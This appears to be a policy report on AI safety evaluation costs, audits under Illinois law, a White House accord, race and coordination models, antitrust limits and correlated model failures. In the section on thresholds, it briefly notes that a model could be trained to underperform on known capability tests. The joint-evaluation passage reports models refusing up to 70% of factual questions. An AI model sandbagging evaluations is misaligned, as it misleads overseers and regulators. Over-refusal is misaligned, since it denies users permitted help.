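The laws differ far more in their penalties than in what they require. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, 300 times the highest Illinois fine for a single violation.

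### What the Illinois audit involves

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and risk reports, and must assess its internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could still get a good report.

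Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. But the developer chooses the auditor, so the auditor is still under pressure to be lenient.

Auditors see all the material they reasonably need, unredacted, though a developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report with a summary. State officials also receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper notes that the law gives them no explicit right to see the full report.

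Brundage and colleagues expect a "moderate" audit, which includes checking whether staff followed written procedures, to cost $1 million or more. Skipping it would be a poor way to save money. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, but the fine for skipping the audit again could be $3 million, and customers would hear about it.

New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois lawmakers also faced strong lobbying, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI. The $500 million exemption makes it less convincing that a large company would support the rule because it hurts smaller rivals more. Anthropic and OpenAI were already using outside evaluators, so the law would add less to their costs than to those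 of a competitor that had none.

Illinois and New York also charge large developers for the cost of running the system. In Illinois, each pays a "pro rata share" of the state's costs, but the law doesn't specify whether shares are equal or depend on revenue. If they are equal, each developer's fee rises as the number of developers falls. For example, if administration cost $2 million a year, six developers would each owe about $333,000, and three would each owe about $667,000. These sums are too small to push any developer out of the market.

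The law may not survive in its present form. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois passed it even though the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers. They suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028, which would find problems early but add the cost of an extra audit.

### The White House accord

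On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also keeps models from breaking into computer systems.
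2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law, but the accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

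The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies face no penalties for missing the deadlines.

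Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but not much time to choose one carefully. The choice matters because the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks, and still publish a favourable report.

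Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still a good one, because the accord gives a $300,000 audit that relies on the audited company's own documents as much weight as a resident team costing $2.4 million a year. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the auditors' work. Desai also warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers.

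A signatory could fix some of this by writing Illinois's independence rules into its auditor's contract now, so that the same auditor could do the Illinois audit in 2028. Congress could go further with the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that, according to DLA Piper, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

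The accord also covers only five of the nine developers most clearly at the frontier. Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign it. An audit costing a few million dollars a year is unlikely to put the signatories at a serious disadvantage, but an agreement to delay risky releases would be much harder to keep with four competitors outside it.

### How thresholds work and fail

The state laws place almost no burden on developers with less than $500 million in revenue. If they train a large enough model, they still have to publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework or an audit.

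The cost jumps when a company's revenue passes $500 million. In the central estimate above, audits and compliance staff cost $7.4 million a year, or about 1.5% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. If the company keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as margin, it needs another $14.8 million in sales to recover that cost. A company with $499 million in revenue would therefore be slightly better off staying there than growing to $510 million. Ewens and colleagues found that American companies have clustered below stock-market thresholds for much the same reason. AI companies are less likely to hold back growth, because a developer whose revenue triples every year would outgrow that $14.8 million range in about ten days.

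A gradual scale would remove most of the jump. For example, a developer with $500 million in revenue might need a basic audit every two years, and one with $5 billion might need a deeper audit every year. Illinois's 90-day grace period only delays the cost, and it may be too short to find a good auditor while there are so few.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it sells much, as xAI did. The laws count affiliates' revenue, so they cover a small laboratory owned by a large company but can exempt an independent one.

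The computing threshold can miss capable models for a different reason. A standard approximation for the computation used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one, for a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

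The problem gets worse as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The state laws count the computation used for the original training and later fine-tuning, but not for running the finished model, so letting a model use more tokens when it runs can make it much more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

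Regulators have some ways to keep the rules current. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if it is capable or widely used enough. According to Gluck, New York's regulator can make its own rules under the RAISE Act, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

A cheap capability test would be a better filter than either threshold. Ten runs of "The Last Ones" with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $12 at the price AISI gives. A government could run such a test on every major new model and require full evaluation only of those that scored above a set level. The main weakness is that a developer could train its model to do badly on a test it knew about, so testers would need to keep some tasks secret and change them often.

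### Paying for a test once

Governments can cover part of the fixed cost by building tests themselves. In May 2026, the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CGTN (2026). An executive order on June 2 then set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

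When taxpayers fund the tests, a developer with one release a year benefits as much as one with ten. If nine developers split AISI's budget of about $85 million equally, each would pay about $9.4 million, though much of that would fund research other than testing. Government testers usually see a model only when it is nearly finished, so a developer would still need its own tests during training, and staff who could understand the results.

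Public testers also need enough capacity to test models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's capacity, and a government could weaken it by cutting the centre's budget.

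Open tools such as AISI's Inspect and METR's Hawk save each developer from building the same software. A company that would otherwise need five engineers for this, at $400,000 a year each, could save up to $2 million a year by using free tools. The tools don't reduce the larger costs of writing good tasks and paying people to attempt them.

Shared tools also make it easier to record results consistently. Another tester can reuse a score only if the record includes at least the exact model version, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts, and whether the safety filters were on. Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, but doesn't prescribe a common one.

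Good records would let several authorities accept the results of one test. If three authorities each wanted the same set of long tasks, which costs $200,000 to run, accepting one another's results would save the developer $400,000. It would save far more if the authorities would otherwise have tested one after another and delayed the release.

The Illinois law allows a limited form of this. A developer can satisfy it by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent, provided the rule has similar or stricter requirements for audits and incident reports. The accord almost certainly wouldn't count, because it imposes no requirements. The provision doesn't cover European rules either, so a developer might pay for an Illinois audit and an EU evaluation in the same year. It could still hire one team for both and reuse much of the evidence.

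SOC 2, a standard type of report on a company's security and data controls, is a useful precedent from business software. A supplier pays an accountant for one report and shows it to many customers, who might otherwise each want their own inspection. Desai describes a new product that combines SOC 2 with quarterly technical tests, offered by the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. Such a report could help a small developer sell to banks and hospitals. It is less suited to deciding whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon, because that takes other skills and more sensitive information.

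### What six developers could save by pooling

Companies could also build tests together without waiting for a government. The six signatories of the accord already plan to meet about standards, so they are an obvious group to start with. The figures below assume, as in the first cost example, that building tests costs $30 million a year and testing each model costs $2 million.

| Cost per model | Own test suite | Suite shared equally by six |
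|---|---|---|
| Developer with one release a year | $32 million | $7 million |
| Developer with ten releases a year | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Difference | $27 million | $4.5 million |

Sharing among six companies removes five sixths of the cost advantage of having many releases. In practice the saving would be smaller, because each company needs some staff of its own. If each kept a $10 million team and the six shared the other $20 million, each would pay $13.3 million a year, and the difference in cost per model would be $12 million.

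Saving $25 million a year hardly matters to the largest companies, but it would help a small developer a lot. In the earlier example of a separate market with five small developers, the full cost of evaluation lowered the number of developers the market could support to 4.4. Cutting the cost of building tests to $5 million per developer would raise that number to 4.7.

The companies that would gain most from a pool are therefore the least likely to be able to start one. Large developers might still join to get better tests or to persuade regulators to accept their results. They might also want to keep others out, since an outsider would pay $30 million for what costs a member $5 million. Regulators should insist on open membership. This wouldn't hurt existing members, because a seventh company paying an equal share would lower everyone's cost to $4.3 million. Charging by revenue would help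 newcomers even more, since a developer with 1% of the group's revenue would pay $300,000.

### What sharing puts at risk

When developers share a test, they all miss the dangers it fails to detect. Suppose six models all have a dangerous ability, and any one test suite has a 10% chance of missing it. If the developers share one suite, there is a 10% chance that it misses the ability in all six models. If each developer used a different suite and the suites failed independently, that chance would be one in a million, and the first developer to find the ability could warn the others.

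Real test suites don't fail independently, because their designers read the same research and often hire the same experts, so the advantage of separate suites is much smaller than those numbers. A shared suite could also be better than any one company's. If each of the six companies paid $10 million instead of the $30 million it spends alone in this example, the pool would have $60 million, twice one company's budget, and each company would still save $20 million.

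Sharing a test suite also makes leaks more likely and more harmful. More people handle the tasks, and a member might train on them to improve its scores. When tasks from a private suite get into training data, only one company has to replace them, whereas a leak from the shared suite would leave all six without a test, and writing new tasks may take months. The usual protection is to let a neutral organisation hold the tasks and return only the results. That makes it harder for developers to find out why a model failed, so the organisation would need to publish a few examples and replace them as they went out of date.

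A mixture of shared and private tests would keep most of the saving. If each developer paid $5 million for its share of the common suite and another $5 million for its own tests, evaluation would cost $12 million per model for the company with one release and $3 million for the company with ten. The private tests should cover the same dangers by different methods, and people from outside the pool should write them where possible. Otherwise the developers would pay extra for tests that repeat the common suite's mistakes.

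## Would fewer developers find it easier to coordinate on safety?

Fewer developers would probably find it somewhat easier to reach and keep a safety agreement. But their number matters less than whether they can see what their rivals are doing and whether one company can win the race permanently. In most race models, risk rises with the number of competitors, but a rule binding all of them would reduce risk much more than removing one competitor would. An agreement within one country may also give developers only a few extra months if foreign developers are close behind.

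### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

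A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, a safe win by another team is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it x/n on average. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

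se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding a team raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

| Number of teams (μ = 1) | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
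| 6 | 83% | 67% |
| 9 | 89% | 78% |

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Each extra team adds less risk than the one before. When e is 1, a third team adds 17 percentage points and a ninth adds 1.4. If evaluation costs have a 3% chance of removing one of five developers, as estimated above, they lower the risk by only about 0.15 points on average.

Hostility matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula depends only on the product of the two, e × n. Halving hostility among six teams has the same effect as reducing their number to three. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one way to reduce hostility, which is for developers to promise to share extremely large profits. A company would then be less badly off if it lost.

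Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk for three teams rises from 67% to 75% when μ and e are both 1.

Adding teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% when μ is 5, but raises it from 56% to 72% when μ is 1. So fewer teams are safer if cutting corners gives a big advantage, but not always if skill decides the race.

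### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release AI systems every few months, and several could do serious harm at the same time.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total budget among more companies shifts money towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects a net loss from reaching AGI, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway.

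Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies there are. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that with few companies, extra resources may improve safety because each can devote more to it. Limiting computing power could therefore increase risk when there are few companies. A cautious public project could help by giving private companies a reason to slow down.

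Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race numerically. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power it devotes to making models more capable. Reaching the end early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company destroys every company's future profits.

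| Case | Length of the race (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies, one of which slows down alone | Differs by company | 57% |
| A common rule for all companies | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between rows are more informative. Going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for three lowers it by 69. Going from five to four doesn't lower it, because all the companies are already spending as much on research as the model allows. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%.

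The number of companies also affects how rivals respond when one slows down a little. In Gan's model, they slow down too if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of companies. With two companies, this condition always holds. With three, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and with six, more than 24 times. This is one of the better arguments for having few companies, because it means one company's restraint is more likely to spread.

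In the baseline, Gan assumes that adding companies doesn't increase the danger at a given pace. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may race less hard as more join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

### When can companies keep an agreement?

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish one another for breaking a promise. Suppose N companies split a gain of G equally in each period that they all keep an agreement. A company that cheats takes all of G once, but the agreement then collapses and nobody gains anything more.

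Let δ be the weight each company puts on the next period compared with this one. At 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the agreement is worth G/N + δG/N + δ²G/N and so on, which adds up to G/(N(1 − δ)). That is at least as much as the G from cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The weight has to be at least 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. Agreements are harder to keep in larger groups because each company has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

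A period is the time it takes the others to notice cheating and respond. If that takes L years, and δ is the weight companies give to gains one year away, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/N. The table assumes companies discount future gains by 10% a year. The last column adds a 30% chance each year that the contest ends for everyone in the agreement, for example because an outsider wins.

| Time before the others respond | Largest group that can keep the agreement | The same, with a 30% yearly chance that the contest ends |
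|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 126 | 27 |
| 1 year | 11 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | None |

Detecting cheating faster helps far more than removing a company or two. If cheating is never detected, it goes unpunished, and no group, however small, can keep the agreement.

The condition also fails if a cheater can win permanently. It then gets G in every later period and the others can no longer punish it, which beats a share of G/N for any δ below 1. Fear of disaster could still hold a company back. If cheating has a probability q of destroying everything, and keeping the agreement is safe, the agreement holds only if q is at least 1 − 1/N. To keep the agreement, a company would have to put the chance that cheating ends in disaster at 50% or more with one rival, and at 83% or more with five.

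Even a shared risk of disaster may not stop a company from racing if it expects its rival to race anyway, since it then faces that risk whether or not it holds back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains a large advantage, players race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If development gets ahead of what safety research can handle, it risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. When that risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable. The model has only two companies, so it doesn't show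 how a third would change the result.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safer in a different situation, where teams race once and have no agreement to enforce, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. Companies with an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it, and an auditor could tell them without revealing how capable each company's models are.

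Evaluation could therefore make coordination easier by shortening the time before others respond. If a resident team of auditors cut that time from a year to a month, the largest workable group in the last column would grow from two to 27. Such a team would cost about $2.4 million a year per company, by the estimate above. It would also need reliable records of processor use to catch a secret training run.

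Unequal positions can also strain an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove human participants towards unsafe choices. A group of three developers with one struggling member might be less stable than a larger group of equals.

### What coordination has happened so far?

Governments have arranged most of the coordination so far. In July 2023 the White House secured safety commitments from seven companies, according to AP's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has produced shared guidance on testing but has not limited how fast its members develop models.

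The clearest case of rivals cooperating directly is the joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes.

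The exercise was modest, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to delay anything. It would also be hard to extend to a larger group. For every pair to test each other's models, nine developers would need 36 exercises, six would need 15, and three would need three. With a shared auditor, each extra developer would add only one more company to examine.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers agreed to have ways of shutting down models under their control and to support outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

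The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on either list from the nine that more clearly count as frontier developers.

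The small number of developers can't explain this pattern by itself. Google and Meta signed the White House accord in September but not the Paris Call in November. The number of developers hardly changed in between, but a different government was asking. The companies weren't simply following orders, though. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump and drafted it, according to reports cited by Stan (2026) in *'This is a start'*, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing.

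A government can probably bring all the relevant developers together more easily when there are few of them. The joint evaluation involved only two companies, which is some evidence that small numbers also help without a government. The evidence is weak because this is a single case and it required very little sacrifice from either company. Agreeing to slow down would be a much harder test of whether small numbers help.

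### What competition law allows

The companies came closer to that test in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Within weeks, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of agreeing to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

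American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge many others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards fall under this more lenient test.

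Joint work on safety tests should therefore be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to delay better models is riskier, because customers would get worse models than competition would have given them. Regulators are wary because the repeated-game condition is also the textbook condition for keeping a price cartel together. Whatever helps a few developers keep a safety promise would also help them keep prices high.

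AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and suggests other ways to structure safety talks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, and more freedom to do so than the debate suggests.

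These positions are partly compatible. Companies could be free to share test methods and incident reports under existing law but still need an exemption to agree on a pace. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recommends sharing sensitive safety information through a third party, either a government or a private body, because direct exchanges could break antitrust law. An auditor that already works for several developers could be that third party.

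A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind companies that refused to sign. But incumbents might help write the rule and use it to keep newcomers out. An exemption limited to specific safety measures, with a regulator present and an expiry date, would be easier to justify than the broad one the companies want.

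### Should there be a single project?

The extreme case of having fewer developers is merging the leading ones into a single company. In Gan's model, a single company has no rival to beat and bears all the danger its speed creates, so it would choose the same slow pace as a group under a common rule. Merging would also end duplicate safety work and make cheating between the former rivals impossible.

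In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would eventually take over the largest training runs. Belfield argues that the partnership could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by technology companies or a single country. Access to scarce advanced chips would give companies and governments a reason to join.

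In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, found it unclear how merging Western AGI projects would affect racing and security. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might see a government-backed project as a threat and speed up its own. A single project might be better protected from spies, but it would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

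Their doubts about racing expose a weakness in the argument for a single project. Gan's single company is slow because it has no competitor anywhere. A Western project with a Chinese rival would be in a two-player race, possibly a more hostile one than the race it replaced. A common rule with outside monitoring could slow companies down without merging them, and would be easier to undo if it went wrong. The argument for merging is stronger if monitoring proves impossible, because a merged project doesn't need to check whether its former rivals are cheating.

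### When foreign developers are close behind

Six of the nine clearer frontier developers are American and three are Chinese. If one American company left, the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, with μ and e at 1, would fall from 89% to 87.5%. Merging all six American companies would leave four teams and a risk of 75%. That calculation assumes every team is equally likely to win, which exaggerates the effect of the Chinese developers while they are behind.

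If the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind, American companies could slow down for about that long to work on safety before a Chinese developer caught up. In Gan's model, even a common rule that delayed arrival by 12 months would lower the risk only from 75% to 47%, and reaching the 6% result would take a delay of more than four years. A domestic agreement could therefore allow time for a thorough round of testing, but not for solving a hard research problem.

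The time available could be longer if followers depend on the leaders. Developers that learn from the published methods or outputs of American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Restraint by one country might also make its rivals more likely to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. If they are right, racing on the assumption that China will never slow down could make China less likely to slow down.

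An agreement that included China would do more for safety coordination than another merger between American developers, but it looks difficult. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart. The number of companies that would have to take part is manageable, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, but few of them could afford to compete at the frontier. Belfield expected that international rules would need to cover only five to ten companies, because the largest training runs depend on chips from a handful of suppliers. This reasoning weakens as developers learn to train strong models with less computing power, as DeepSeek has.

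## Would fewer developers mean shared failures and weaker checks?

Fewer developers would mean fewer places for a serious failure to start, but also fewer chances to catch it. Which effect is larger depends on the type of harm. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, so extra developers add less protection than they would if their models failed independently. Rivals are probably more useful as checks on one another, because they give staff, customers and outside evaluators somewhere else to go.

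### When one failure is enough, and when everyone has to fail

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a serious safety failure in a given year. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

Some harms need only one failure. Someone who wants help making a weapon can try every company's model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. If N developers fail independently, then

chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.95^N

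This is 9.8% for two developers and 22.6% for five, so having more developers is worse.

Other harms happen only if every developer fails, so having more developers makes them much less likely. For example, several companies' models might check the same power-grid software for a security hole, and one success would be enough to get it fixed. The chance that all N developers fail is 0.05^N, which is 0.25% for two developers and about 0.00003% for five.

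That enormous advantage depends on the failures being independent. Suppose instead that all the developers fail or succeed together a share c of the time, for some common reason, and fail independently the rest of the time. Then

chance that all fail = c × 0.05 + (1 − c) × 0.05^N

| Illustration with a 5% failure chance | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails, independent failures | 9.8% | 22.6% |
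| At least one fails, c = 0.5 | 7.4% | 13.8% |
| All fail, independent failures | 0.25% | 0.00003% |
| All fail, c = 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.5% |

With c at 0.5, five developers are hardly better than two at preventing a harm that happens only if all of them fail. But shared causes reduce the risk from harms that take only one failure, because more of the failures happen at the same time.

In this formula, c is also the correlation between any two developers' failures, so studies of how often models make the same mistakes give a rough idea of its size.

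### How often do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 difficult medical cases, nearly all with an X-ray or other image, and had doctors grade the answers. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, compared with about six expected if their failures had been independent. On average, any two systems got the same verdict on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected by chance, a correlation of about 0.23. With c at 0.23 and the systems' actual failure rates, the formula predicts 10.5 shared failures, close to the actual 11.

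Even a correlation that low removes most of the benefit of having several developers. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of failing and c is 0.23, all five would fail together 1.1% of the time, more than 30,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. But ClinEdge is a small set of cases chosen to be hard, and every system failed at least three quarters of them. Rare safety failures could be more or less correlated than these.

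Larger studies have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Frontier models are all accurate, so they may be especially prone to shared errors.

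Some of this agreement may come from differences in how hard the questions are. Suppose two models get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Each scores 80%. If all questions were equally hard, two unrelated models with that score would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. These two would match on 76%, even if their results on the hard questions were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used. Most of the correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative.

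Jo and colleagues also found a serious problem with that correction. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, although those models probably share much of their design and training data. If every model in a study fails a question for the same reason, the method counts the question as hard, so a real monoculture can be almost undetectable in the data.

For safety, a shared failure matters more than its cause. If every model misses a security hole because it is hard to find, another developer's model won't catch it either. The cause still affects the remedy, since more varied training would help with a shared blind spot but might do nothing for a problem that is too hard.

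Forecasting seems to give much higher correlations, but the numbers are misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two people both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake.

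Copies of a single model are even less independent. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is ρ, then N forecasters are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, the seven medical systems were worth about three. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but using several companies' models does seem to add some protection.

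That protection has limits. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did poorly on the same 43 of 615 questions. Taking the best of the three answers to each question would have raised the average score from 88.4% for the best single model to 92.8%, but only if someone could tell which answer was best. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a tester showed three leading models a picture of camphor cubes and asked in Tamil whether they were edible. All three mistook the camphor, which is poisonous, for sugar, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

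### What happens when many buyers use the same model?

If there were fewer developers, more hospitals, banks and employers would use the same model. Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

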